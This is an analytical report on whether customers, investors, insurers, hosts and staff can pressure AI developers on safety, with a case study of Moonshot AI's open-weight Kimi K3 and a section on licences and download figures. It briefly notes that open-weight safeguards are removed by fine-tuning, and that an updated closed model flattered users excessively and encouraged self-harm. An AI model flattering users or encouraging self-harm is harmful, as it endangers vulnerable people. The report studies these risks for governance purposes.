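# AI developers largely beyond the reach of commercial pressure

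## What commercial pressure is and which developers may escape it

Commercial pressure is the influence that customers, investors, lenders, insurers and business partners have over a company because it needs their money or cooperation. It matters in artificial intelligence because the developers of the most capable systems have mostly written their own safety rules. A developer's safety framework is its published account of how it tests for severe risks and when it will hold back a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025, and found that most risk management in the field was still voluntary. Where the law does not require a company to follow its framework, the outsiders best placed to insist on it are those who can withdraw their money or cooperation.

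Some developers may not need customers' business very much. A company can give its model away as a free download, rely on funding from a government that doesn't seek a profit, or put the model inside an app that people already use for something else. This raises the questions of how much of the risk from the most capable AI comes from such developers, and what could discipline them if customers and investors cannot.

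### How the pressure is meant to work

Suppose a developer promises not to release any model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen unless it has added extra protections. It publishes its test results. A large customer's security team and an insurer's analyst read them and decide that the protections are weak. The customer cancels its contract, and the insurer raises the developer's premium. Short of revenue, the developer strengthens the protections or delays its next release. In general, the developer discloses, outsiders judge, they withdraw their business or charge more, and the developer responds. Each step depends on the ones before it.

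Each route by which the pressure arrives is a channel. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, describe four mechanisms that could carry it: insurance, auditing, the standards that buyers set when they purchase, and the checks that investors make before they put money in. Standardised disclosure underlies all four, since nobody can price a risk they cannot see. Tomei and colleagues do not claim that markets alone would protect the public, and a formula they use helps to explain why. They write the value of an AI investment to a market actor as

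RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

where RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) the expected return, σ(X) the spread of possible returns and λ the actor's dislike of uncertainty. A riskier developer has a larger σ(X), so a cautious investor values it less. But E(X) counts the investor's own returns, and leaves out harm to third parties unless someone deliberately adds it. An investor could price a developer perfectly well by this formula and still ignore most of the cost of a pandemic. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, makes a similar point about lawsuits: a developer will discount the damages from a catastrophe, because after a catastrophe it could not pay them anyway.

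### The origin of the idea in bank regulation

Bank regulators call commercial pressure "market discipline", and they built it into their rules long before anyone proposed it for AI. In June 1999, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision proposed new rules on bank capital, which is, roughly, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The proposal had three "pillars": minimum capital requirements, review by supervisors, and public disclosure. According to the Committee's *A New Capital Adequacy Framework* (2000), if a bank publishes how much capital it holds and what risks it runs, market participants can assess whether the capital is adequate, and the prospect of their assessment gives the bank a strong incentive to behave safely. *Disclosure as a Supervisory Tool* (Lopez, 2003) identifies these participants as the bank's customers, its trade counterparties and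 the investors in its securities. The Committee issued the disclosure requirements in 2004 as part of the Basel II accord. It enhanced them in 2009 and revised them again in 2015, according to the news report *Basel releases new disclosure rules* (2015).

The Basel Committee intended disclosure to work alongside capital rules and supervisors with legal powers, and the disclosure is compulsory. Under the version of the Committee's *Disclosure requirements* that takes effect in January 2027, banks fill in common templates so that readers can compare them, and a senior officer must attest in writing that the figures went through the bank's agreed internal controls. Banks' disclosures were less complete when they had more choice. Lopez cites a survey in which internationally active banks disclosed 63% of the items on a list of 104 questions in 2001, up from 57% two years earlier.

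AI developers' frameworks are closer to that earlier, patchier state. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update*, an Australian government summary of an update to the international report, notes that implementation of the 12 companies' frameworks can be mixed and that outsiders struggle to verify the commitments. Thomas adds that the details an outsider would need, such as those on training data and safety evaluations, are either proprietary or known to staff but not written down.

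### Monitoring a firm and influencing it

Better disclosure would help outsiders judge a developer, but it would not guarantee that the developer took any notice. In *Market Discipline in the Governance of U.S. Bank Holding Companies*, Bliss and Flannery (2002) distinguished monitoring from influence. Monitoring is investors' ability to assess a firm's condition accurately, and influence is their ability to make its managers act on that assessment. Market discipline needs both. Investors may know exactly how badly a firm is doing and sell its shares, while its managers carry on as before.

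There was already good evidence for monitoring in banking, so Bliss and Flannery looked for influence. The working version of their paper, Bliss and Flannery (2000), covers 107 US bank holding companies (the parent companies that own banks) between 1986 and 1997. It tests for two things, both of which real influence requires. The first is that movements in a bank's share and bond prices help to predict what its managers do over the following three quarters, such as changing the dividend, issuing shares or altering the number of staff. The second is that prices move when managers do something unexpected, as they should if investors care about the action.

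Past price movements helped predict 12 of the 18 managerial actions. But share prices reacted significantly to surprises in only three or four of them, depending on how the model handled returns, and bond prices to just one. In the few cases where both results held for the same action, managers had mostly acted in the way investors disliked. Bliss and Flannery concluded that day-to-day influence was "more a matter of faith than of empirical evidence", and that supervisors would be unwise to rely on investors to restrain banks' risk-taking.

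They acknowledge that their method probably understates investors' influence, because it cannot detect a manager who avoids a risky move for fear of how investors would react. They also accept that investors have power in extreme cases. Penn Central, an American railway company, had to file for bankruptcy when lenders refused to renew its short-term debt. But they could not find the routine, corrective influence that regulators hoped for.

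Later evidence is somewhat more favorable to market discipline. *Do Stock Markets Discipline US Bank Holding Companies* (Baele, De Bruyckere and colleagues, 2014) studied 899 bank holding companies from 1991 to 2007 and looked only at strong risk signals, as when a bank's share price had been far more volatile than those of its best-performing peers. Managers who received such a signal raised their target capital buffer and reduced their bank's liquidity risk, though Baele and colleagues caution that unobserved action by supervisors may explain part of this. Together, the two studies suggest that investors can influence a firm when the signal is strong but can't be relied on to correct ordinary, gradual lapses. A slow weakening of a developer's safety testing would probably be a gradual lapse.

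Influence can also encourage risk-taking. Hughes, Mester and Moon (2016) used data from 2007 and 2013 and found that market discipline rewarded risk-taking at some of the largest US financial institutions. Thomas describes the same problem in AI, where a company that spends more on safety releases its models later, loses customers, and may lose the investors it needs to pay for the next generation of computing. He attributes Anthropic's decision to abandon a safety guarantee for new models to this competition. That explanation suits his argument for a compulsory industry regulator, but the mechanism is plausible. A developer that escapes commercial pressure also escapes the pressure to release early, so whether it becomes more dangerous depends on what its owners or backers want instead.

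### Frontier models, weights and safeguards

The frontier is the level of the most capable AI models at a given date, so a model that was at the frontier last year may be ordinary now. Frontier risk is the risk of large-scale harm from models at or near that level, through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Using a model to break into a power grid, for example, is misuse. As used here, the term excludes gradual effects such as changes in the job market, which Bengio and colleagues class as systemic risks.

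A model consists largely of its weights, which *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes as the numerical parameters that define its behaviour. Training sets these numbers, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run and alter the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call such models open source, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of them come without the training data and code that produced them. A closed model stays on computers that its developer or a licensed partner controls, and users reach it through a service. Whoever runs the service can withdraw the model at any time, but copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded keep working whatever the developer decides.

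Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Some are trained into the model, such as refusing to explain how to culture a pathogen. Others surround it, such as a filter that scans each request before it reaches the model. The developer of a closed model can run both kinds and tighten them after release. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the surrounding filters are not included. Each new operator decides whether to install any, and anyone with the skill can retrain the model to stop refusing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes safeguards on released weights as relatively easy to remove and the spread of the risk as irreversible.

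### Where the pressure may fail

A developer that only publishes weights has no contract with its users beyond a licence. Users pay nothing and hold no account, so if they delete the model because they dislike its safety record, the developer loses no income and may never find out. In their framework, Tse and colleagues write that such a developer cannot monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source. Z.AI, a Chinese developer that has released open models itself, co-wrote the framework, so this is not a hostile outsider's description. The response step is also weaker, because a developer that regrets a release can change its next model but cannot recall the last one.

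Monitoring, however, may be easier for open-weight models than for closed ones. Tse and colleagues list outside scrutiny among the benefits of openness, because independent researchers can examine the model directly and compare its behaviour with the developer's claims. An open-weight developer may therefore be easy to monitor but hard to influence, which is why Bliss and Flannery's distinction between the two matters here.

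A state-backed developer, one that a government funds, owns or guarantees, may face little commercial pressure. Private investors can threaten to stop paying when they expect a poor return, but a government that wants a national AI industry for security or prestige does not need a return and may keep paying through losses and scandals. Economists call the expectation of such a rescue a soft budget constraint. State backing differs from state direction, in which a government tells a developer what to build or release. A wholly private company can be state-directed.

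Other firms have captive distribution, meaning that their model reaches people through a product they already use for other reasons, as when a messaging app adds an AI assistant. People joined the app because their friends were on it, so leaving over a safety failure in the assistant would mean leaving their friends too. Some of these firms also have a controlling owner. Shareholders can vote out the managers of most listed companies, but if one person holds a majority of the votes, the others can do little except sell their shares.

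The three situations can overlap in one company, and they affect more than the developers in them. *Self-Regulation Meets the Open-Weight Problem*, published in the newsletter Free Systems in July 2026, argued that an industry can govern itself credibly only if companies lose by staying out and enough of them take part to prevent free-riding. Its example of the difficulty was Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer was about to publish the weights. It rated Kimi K3 nearly as powerful as Anthropic's Fable on a range of coding tasks, but without Fable's guardrails. This was a first impression, with more to be learned once the weights were out. If the rating is even roughly right, customers who hold one developer to its promises may find comparable capability elsewhere without such promises.

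A developer entirely free of commercial pressure may still add little to frontier risk if its models are far behind. The share of risk that comes from such developers depends partly on the capability lag, which is the time an open-weight model takes to match a capability that first appeared in a closed one, and partly on how well their safeguards hold. It may also differ by type of harm. Tse and colleagues think open release adds to misuse and accident risks, but they found no substantial evidence that it raises the risk of loss of control compared with closed release. Where these developers account for a large share of the risk and commercial pressure on them is weak, the alternatives include laws, export rules, and a hosting company's refusal to carry a model.

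A developer in one of these groups may still be within reach of commercial pressure, so each has to be assessed individually. A company that publishes weights may also sell a hosted version to businesses that care about safety. A state-backed laboratory may depend on a foreign chip supplier, and a founder with most of the votes may still need to borrow. An assessor has to consider the five channels (customers, investors, lenders, insurers and business partners) one at a time and ask whether the developer would change its conduct to keep each one.

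## Testing whether commercial pressure reaches a developer

A developer will change its conduct to keep customers or investors only if it depends on them and they can see how it behaves on safety, care about what they see, and are able to leave. For example, a customer who worries a great deal about safety but can't tell a strong safeguard from a weak one has about as much effect as a customer who never thinks about it.

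The test below applies these four questions to five groups: paying customers, investors and lenders, insurers, suppliers and distribution partners, and staff. Investors and lenders form one group because both supply money. Staff are not a commercial party in the usual sense, but a developer also needs their cooperation, and they can resign.

This test is original to this report. It is based on Bliss and Flannery's distinction between monitoring and influence, and has one question about monitoring and three about influence. Nobody has yet compared its scores with what developers later did, so it is better for identifying where pressure cannot work than for proving that it does.

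### Answering the four questions

The assessor can start with dependence, which is usually the easiest to check. It consists of what the developer would lose if the whole group left, and how soon it could find a replacement. The assessor can work out most of this from revenue by product, cash in hand and the date of the next fund-raising. The developer depends less on the group if a backer would cover the loss. According to BIS (2003), a speech on market discipline from the Bank for International Settlements, prices and funding conditions tend to reflect a firm's condition as long as there is enough information about it and little prospect of outside help shielding its claimants from losses.

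The question about seeing is a question about monitoring. Bliss and Flannery require that the information be public and that the private benefit of monitoring outweigh its cost. A fund with a billion dollars at stake can pay someone to read a long technical report, but a person with a monthly subscription won't read it. The answer is therefore yes only if there is a short public finding that a layperson can follow, or if some member of the group has the money and motive to do the monitoring.

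Whether a group cares about safety is the hardest thing to establish, because nearly everybody says they do. Better evidence is something the group insisted on or gave up, such as a safety clause in a contract or a purchase cancelled after a bad test result. People within one channel may also want opposite things. Bliss and Flannery point out that bondholders mainly want to avoid a default, while shareholders may prefer a riskier strategy if the expected return is high enough. They found that, after subtracting general market movements, a bank's shares and bonds moved in opposite directions in 45% of the quarterly observations. If a developer has both shareholders and lenders, the assessor should score them separately.

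The threat of leaving puts pressure on a developer only if customers or shareholders can leave and their leaving would harm the developer. A shareholder in a private company may be unable to find a buyer. A customer may be free to cancel at any time, but if others are waiting to sign up, the developer loses nothing. In that case, only a large group leaving together would make a difference.

Each answer is yes, no or unknown, and a channel works only if all four are yes. Averaging the answers would be a mistake, because three yeses cannot make up for a no or an unknown. An answer without evidence counts as unknown rather than no. A group with a yes on dependence and leaving but not on the other two is still worth noting, because it could do the developer real damage, even though nothing shows that it would do so over safety.

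### Moonshot AI in July 2026

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company founded in 2023 by the AI researcher Yang Zhilin, makes the Kimi assistant and the models behind it. On 17 July 2026 it unveiled Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and at first offered it only through its own service. Two days later it stopped taking new consumer subscriptions because requests had far exceeded its forecasts and were approaching the limits of its computing clusters. Existing subscribers kept their access, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Moonshot pauses Kimi subscriptions amid hot demand, IPO push*. Moonshot published the model's weights on 27 July.

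Those weights came with a new licence, which Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, compared with the licence for Kimi K2, a model from July 2025. For K2, Moonshot had made one change to a standard permissive licence, requiring any product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. The K3 licence goes further by requiring a "Model as a Service" business to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if the business and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 consecutive months.

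The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* quotes the definition of such a business, which covers companies that let others run or fine-tune the model with meaningful control over its inputs, parameters or training data. It excludes products that embed the model in particular features, and services that only relay requests to a model someone else hosts. TechInformed notes that internal use is also free of these conditions, as long as the user doesn't make the model, its outputs or its capabilities available to third parties.

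In *Kimi's Tightrope*, Graham Webster and Kevin Xu call the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models is above it. In practice, nearly any company needs Moonshot's agreement to sell access to K3, but not to run it privately. The conditions these accounts describe concern money and branding, not safety.

Moonshot's annual recurring revenue (roughly current sales scaled up to a full year) passed $100 million in early March, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026), and reached $300 million in June. More than 70% of revenue came through the company's API, which lets other companies' software call the model, as the Chinese outlet TMTPost reported in *Kimi估值升至315亿美元，ARR突破3亿美元，收入曲线现Anthropic早期特征*.

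Investors were also keen. Around the turn of the year Moonshot had raised $500 million at a valuation of $4.3 billion. In May it raised more than $2 billion from backers including the delivery company Meituan and the telecoms operator China Mobile. In late July it closed a $3.5 billion round at a valuation of $35 billion (S$45.2 billion), after first seeking between $1 billion and $2 billion, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation*. It was also preparing to list its shares in Hong Kong, though the timetable could still change. It had hired Goldman Sachs and China International Capital Corporation as advisers and was unwinding its offshore corporate structure.

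#### Customers

Moonshot depends on its customers collectively, since API sales and subscriptions are its main reported income. Those customers can also switch to one of several rivals. Users of Kimi have an agreement with the company under its terms of service, unlike people who only download its models.

In July, though, no single customer had much bargaining power. Even in March, before K3, some enterprise clients were offering tens of millions of dollars in spending commitments and prepaid guarantees to get priority on Moonshot's computers, CnTechPost reported. Clients who pay in advance for priority aren't well placed to make demands about safeguards. With new subscriptions on hold, a subscriber who cancelled in protest would only have freed some capacity.

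Customers had access to some information about K3's safety. In a preliminary assessment, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, both government bodies, reported that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. This finding is short and clear enough for a corporate buyer to act on, but none of the reports on Moonshot's sales describes a customer who did, so whether customers care is unknown.

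#### Investors and lenders

Dependence on investors changes with time, as Moonshot's case shows. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI closes $500 million Series C to fund Kimi-K3 development* reports that the company held more than $1.4 billion in cash after the round, and that an insider told the Chinese outlet LatePost it was in no rush to go public. An assessor could reasonably have scored its dependence as weak then. By July the company had raised money twice more and was approaching backers about another round. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated that serving K3 to millions of monthly users would probably take billions of dollars in chips and energy, according to The Korea Times' *Kimi K3 developer suspends new subscriptions amid compute constraints* (2026).

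New investors could refuse to invest, which is the form of leaving that matters most to a company that raises funds every few months. Existing investors had fewer ways to leave, but a stock market listing would let them sell their shares more easily. Investors could read the same government assessment as anyone else, and large investors can question the company before investing.

The investors' recorded concerns are mostly about growth. They offered Moonshot far more than it had asked for while a White House official was accusing it of training K3 on restricted Nvidia chips and of distillation, meaning training a model on a competitor's outputs. Moonshot has denied that K3's performance came from distillation. The accusations concern export law and intellectual property, so the investors' calm about them is only weak evidence of how they would react to a safety failure. It does suggest that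 a fairly serious complaint from a foreign government was not enough to deter them. The reports mention no lenders, who might have been more cautious.

#### Suppliers and distribution partners

Moonshot needs other companies' computers. In *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that publishing the weights lets a developer use computing capacity that others have already built. On the day of the release, Willison counted seven providers offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, most of them at Moonshot's own prices. These providers can test the model on their own machines, and can stop offering it and sell another.

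Reports on their dealings with Moonshot give no sign that safety came up. In August Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google over hosting, and wanted up to 30% of the revenue. Business Standard's *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* cites one person familiar with the talks, who listed the unresolved issues as the revenue split, data access and the auditing of token usage (tokens are the units of text that hosts bill for). Databricks, a US data company, sets terms for customers who use Kimi models. These open with two restrictions that protect Moonshot's business, one against building competing models and one against removing Moonshot's notices.

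Moonshot clearly depends on chip suppliers, but US export controls already determine much of what those suppliers may sell to a Chinese company, and export controls are government policy rather than commercial pressure.

#### Insurers and staff

The reports on Moonshot's funding, licence and listing name no insurer, so all four answers are unknown for insurers. A company can also operate with little insurance against the harms at issue, in which case it would not depend on insurers enough for them to put pressure on it. Two of the answers are known for staff, because a developer cannot train a model without skilled researchers, and the people who build its safeguards know how well those safeguards work. Whether Moonshot's researchers would resign over safety, and what they would lose by resigning, is unknown. A prospectus for the Hong Kong listing might answer some of these questions, since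 prospectuses normally describe a company's insurance and workforce.

| Channel | Does Moonshot depend on it? | Can it see safety conduct? | Does it care about safety? | Can it leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying customers | Yes, as a body | Yes | Unknown | Yes |
| Investors and lenders | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Yes, by refusing new money |
| Insurers | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Suppliers and distribution partners | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Yes, for hosts |
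| Staff | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |

No channel gets a yes on all four questions. Customers, investors and hosts can all reach the company and have the means to press for better safeguards on its hosted service, but the evidence doesn't show that they want them enough to act.

#### The copies already downloaded

None of these groups can change a copy of K3 that someone has already downloaded. If investors had forced Moonshot to strengthen K3's safeguards on 28 July, a copy downloaded the day before would have stayed the same. Clark writes in *Import AI 465* that most ideas for AI policy assume a small number of companies that can screen users and filter requests on their own platforms, and that this assumption fails once the weights of a model like K3 are public.

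Cost limits how many people can take advantage of this. The weights fill 1.56 terabytes, and running them takes a great deal of hardware. Herald Business' *Kimi K3 is open-source, but most users will still pay* cites a New York Times report that most users will pay either Moonshot or a licensed host. Commercial pressure could therefore, in principle, reach most of K3's use. But it would miss well-funded groups planning an attack, which have an obvious reason to prefer a private copy.

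#### How the scores aged

By autumn some of these answers needed to be checked again. Moonshot told investors that its annual recurring revenue had topped $1 billion in August and that it expected $2 billion by the end of the year, according to NDTV Profit's *China AI Star Moonshot Eyes $2 Billion Annualized Sales In 2026* (2026). The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* cites a LatePost report that the company had applied confidentially to list in Hong Kong. By November its head of international business was naming Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and the cloud company Nebius as partners, according to *50 Milliarden* on the German site wallstreet-online.

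The listing had moved to the first quarter of 2027, with a target of up to $5 billion, and investors had been selling AI shares. A fund manager says in The Business Times' *China's next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO* that investors are focusing more on return on investment. Moonshot's dependence on hosts and investors had probably grown, and investors had become harder to please. But they wanted profit, so the third answer in their row doesn't change.

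### Three errors in scoring

Chinese developers differ a good deal in how exposed they are to customers and investors, so knowing only that Moonshot was Chinese did not establish that the state stood behind it or that customers and investors didn't matter. A score sheet that would be the same for every developer in a country relies too much on nationality. Z.ai and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so their shareholders can sell on any trading day, which Moonshot's could not. Alibaba has tried offering its most advanced Qwen model only through its own cloud, as Webster and Xu note, while Moonshot needs outside hosts.

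The shortcut fails for American companies too. Meta helped to popularise open-weight language models with Llama in 2023, and it has no more control over a private copy of Llama than K3's developer has over a private copy of K3. Nationality affects the answers through particular facts. US export controls limit the chips a Chinese developer can buy, and the Chinese government has been pressing companies to give up offshore holding structures before they list. Facts like these belong in the rows for suppliers and investors, where someone can check them.

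A single score for a whole company is misleading when its releases differ. OpenAI and Google both publish the weights of some models and keep their most capable ones on services they control, as Krywko describes. One score for either company would be too harsh on its closed models or too generous to its open ones. An assessor who answers both yes and no to the same question and then settles on something in between is making this error.

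The remedy is to score each release separately, along with each route people use to reach it. K3 alone has four routes: Moonshot's own service, a host with an agreement, a host too small to need an agreement, and a private copy. Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and found few users, and according to Webster and Xu, that is why the company decided to publish the weights of later models. For misuse, the least controlled route matters most, because someone blocked on one route can try another.

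The third error is to assume that strong commercial pressure concerns safety. After K3's launch, Z.ai's shares lost more than 40% of their value in two trading days and MiniMax's lost about a quarter, based on daily falls The Korea Times reported. Shares in Chinasoft, a software company that had just announced a partnership with Moonshot, rose by almost 23% in one day. Investors were rewarding a capable model and punishing its competitors. A developer in Z.ai's position would learn that it needed a better model soon, which could well mean less time for safety testing.

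If the developer could win the group back with a lower price, a faster service or a higher benchmark score, the pressure is not about safety. Even an improvement in safety may have a cause other than commercial pressure. In October 2026 Moonshot said that it had reduced the hacking ability of its next model, K3.1 Pro, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The Chinese government had proposed export controls on AI hacking tools only the week before. Those draft controls probably weren't the cause unless Moonshot knew that they were coming, because it had removed the relevant material from the training data, which must have taken longer than a week.

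## Assessing developers that publish model weights

The private copy was the only one of the four routes to Kimi K3 that no customer, investor or host could influence. Any developer that publishes weights makes private copies possible, but many people use a hosted version instead, and some developers earn substantial income from hosting. How much commercial pressure such a developer faces depends largely on how people get its models and where they run them.

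### From upload to private use

A developer usually publishes a model by uploading the weights to a public hub. The main one is Hugging Face, a website where anyone can post or download models. By the end of the upload, the developer has gone from having full control of the model to having very little.

| Step | What the developer can see | What it can change | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
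| Before upload | Its own training data and test results | The whole model | The whole release |
| Download from the hub | A running count | The files and notes on its own page | Its own page, which stops new downloads there |
| Copies on other sites and accounts | Public counts, if it looks | Nothing | Nothing, unless the site helps |
| Fine-tuned versions | Those that people publish and label | Nothing | Nothing, unless the site helps |
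| Hosting by another company | What the host agrees to report | Whatever a contract with the host covers | The host's permission, if the host needed any |
| Private use | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Developers can use the period before upload to release a model in stages. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes developers giving partial access first, so they can watch for unexpected uses and revise their plans while they still can.

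After a developer publishes a model's weights, copying is quick. Interest in a new model peaks almost immediately and lasts about six weeks on average, according to Hugging Face (2026). An outside safety test that takes two months may well come too late to affect most of the copying. Many of the copies come from people with no connection to the developer, who compress a model to run on cheaper hardware, or adapt it to a task, and post the result under their own names. Their versions stay up even if the original developer deletes its page. Unaffiliated developers accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022.

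Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Someone who does this at home or inside a company need not tell anyone. A hosting company is easier to keep track of, but under a permissive licence it can sell access to the model without signing anything or reporting to the developer. The host can still run filters and close accounts, so governments might place safety duties on it.

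### Removing safeguards

A developer can publish its filters along with the weights. Casper and colleagues think this is well worth doing, but users can easily switch a filter off because it is a separate program.

Refusals take more work to remove because they are part of the weights, so a user has to retrain the model. Casper and colleagues write that a user can undo any model's safeguards with enough further training on enough data, so a developer can only hope to make the process laborious. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* also cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for another purpose, and standard tests often did not detect the change.

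A more durable approach may be to filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data, as Moonshot said it had done with hacking material for K3.1 Pro. Casper and colleagues cite two studies in which filtering significantly reduced what models knew about biological risks, and a third that found it ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of open-weight models. They regard filtering hacking material as an open question, because attack and defence draw on much of the same knowledge.

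In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluation then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done the same for private copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Customers and investors could have been just as angry about a problem with that model, but OpenAI could have done much less about it. Their pressure could have affected private copies only if they had applied it before OpenAI uploaded the weights.

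### Licences as a substitute for contracts

An open-weight developer could try to control its users through a licence. Some developers add an acceptable use policy, which lists prohibited uses of the model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found such a policy for only 21.2% of them.

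The figure excludes Alibaba's usage policy for its Qwen models, because neither the models' pages nor their licences mention it. Including it would nearly double the figure, since Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, but a policy that users never see is unlikely to restrain many of them. Most of the 500 models (61.4%) came with permissive open-source licences such as Apache 2.0, which do not list forbidden uses. The Open Source Definition, the standard that such licences follow, prohibits restrictions on fields of use.

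Even where a policy exists, normally only the developer can enforce it, because a member of the public harmed by a breach is not a party to the licence. The developer first has to find out about the breach, and it cannot see what happens on a private machine. Its case could then fail in several ways. US courts have generally been sceptical that people are bound by terms that a website merely links to. If the developer also used a permissive licence, the user can argue that the licence granted broad rights without conditions. Open-source licences also rest on copyright, which requires a human author, and Chae and colleagues think courts may well find that nobody holds copyright in a set of weights.

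Meta wrote its use restrictions, including a ban on military use, into the Llama licence itself, which avoids some of these difficulties. *Beyond the Binary* reports allegations that Llama models served Chinese military purposes anyway. If the allegations are true, Meta would have had to identify the users, win in a court with authority over them, and then trust them to delete their copies to enforce the ban. It is hard to imagine a Chinese court ordering the Chinese military to delete them at the request of an American company.

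Licences work better against businesses that operate in the open. Moonshot can easily identify a hosting company with more than $20 million in revenue, and that company would probably sign an agreement to keep selling K3. Moonshot used this leverage to ask for commercial terms, but a developer could also use it to require large hosts to keep filters switched on, although this would not affect private copies. Competition may discourage such conditions. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) found that Chinese developers had been loosening their terms. Alibaba, for example, restricted two versions of Qwen 2.5 to research in 2024 but released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0 the next year. K3's licence, however, moved towards stricter terms.

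### How widely the models have spread

The most detailed public figures on adoption come from the ATOM project, which campaigns for more open models from American developers. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models, mainly through Hugging Face. Qwen's share of new fine-tuned and adapted versions rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%.

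These percentages depend on a tag that names the parent model. Lambert and Brand counted a new version only if its parent was on their list and it had more than five downloads, and they excluded copies that people had merely repackaged to run on their own computers. The 69% is therefore Qwen's share of the labelled versions that people published on one site in a single month. Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month, which may have raised the figure. Lambert and Brand put Qwen's usual share between May 2025 and March 2026 at 40% or more, still far ahead of anyone else. None of these figures include private fine-tuning, whether by a bank with confidential data or by an attacker.

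Download counts have different faults. Hugging Face records a download whenever anyone requests a model's files, so automated software tests that repeatedly fetch a small model inflate its total, while a company that downloads a model once and runs it for a million customers adds only one. Hugging Face's total also excludes downloads from other hubs. Qwen had about 2.045 billion downloads on Hugging Face in 2026 but more than 3 billion across all platforms, according to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026). Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, gives the same 3 billion as a six-month total, whereas CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body, calls it cumulative. Counts of derived models also differ. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 for Qwen, while an August 2026 report from Hugging Face, which Constellation Research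 quotes, gives 151,448 on Hugging Face. Qwen leads on either count, but anyone who cites one of these numbers should say what it includes.

A larger problem for estimating frontier risk is that the download counts mostly reflect small models. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accounted for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads as all the models from six other developers combined, including OpenAI and Moonshot. Among the largest models, those with more than 250 billion parameters, DeepSeek had 47% of downloads.

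Developers' shares of hosted use are different again. On OpenRouter, the marketplace where several hosts offered K3, DeepSeek handled 31.1% of the text that the leading open models processed in January 2026. Xiaomi handled 27.2%, almost all of it with a model it had released the month before. Qwen's share of fine-tunes is good evidence of what software developers like to build on, but much weaker evidence of who published the most dangerous model, because a capable attacker needs only one download.

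### Why developers give weights away

Alibaba sells cloud computing, and a company that builds on Qwen may well rent computers from Alibaba to run it. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Alibaba markets Qwen as an "AI operating system" for business software, and that Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen3 as the base for its main language model, which could bring more customers to Alibaba's cloud. Rai describes a cycle in which more users produce more adapted versions, which attract more users. Z.ai has no large cloud business, so it appears to work with clients on whatever computers they already rent.

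Other developers follow their competitors in publishing weights. The head of the Chinese search company Baidu had been one of the country's most prominent defenders of closed models, but Baidu published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025. Researchers at these companies also see open release as a way to earn credibility with colleagues abroad, which probably helps with recruitment.

National policy partly explains why Chinese developers publish model weights. The government has promoted open technology since at least its 2017 plan for AI, and presents open models abroad as a fairer alternative to American export controls. Meinhardt and colleagues found that this support has mostly meant creating a favourable environment, although some local governments now offer money to projects that work with open-source communities. They also note that the support could end, since a serious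 accident or a security scare might lead the government to restrict open releases quickly.

Developers outside China also publish weights. The French company Mistral accounted for 57% of new adapted versions in December 2023. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models were the most-downloaded in their size classes in May 2026, with 68.3 million and 37.8 million downloads, according to Lambert and Brand. Google publishes its Gemma models, and Meta and Nvidia released new open models in the summer of 2026. Nvidia sells the chips that most open models run on, so it has reason to want more open models, whoever makes them.

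These motives affect how exposed a developer is to commercial pressure. If it publishes weights to win cloud customers, those customers can withhold their business. If it publishes to sell chips or to gain standing among researchers, the people who download the model matter less to its income, and an assessor should look for commercial pressure elsewhere in the company. Even in the first case, the link between publishing weights and income is loose. Meinhardt and colleagues call the income from open release indirect and say it remains to be seen how lucrative it will be.

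### What openness gives users and the public

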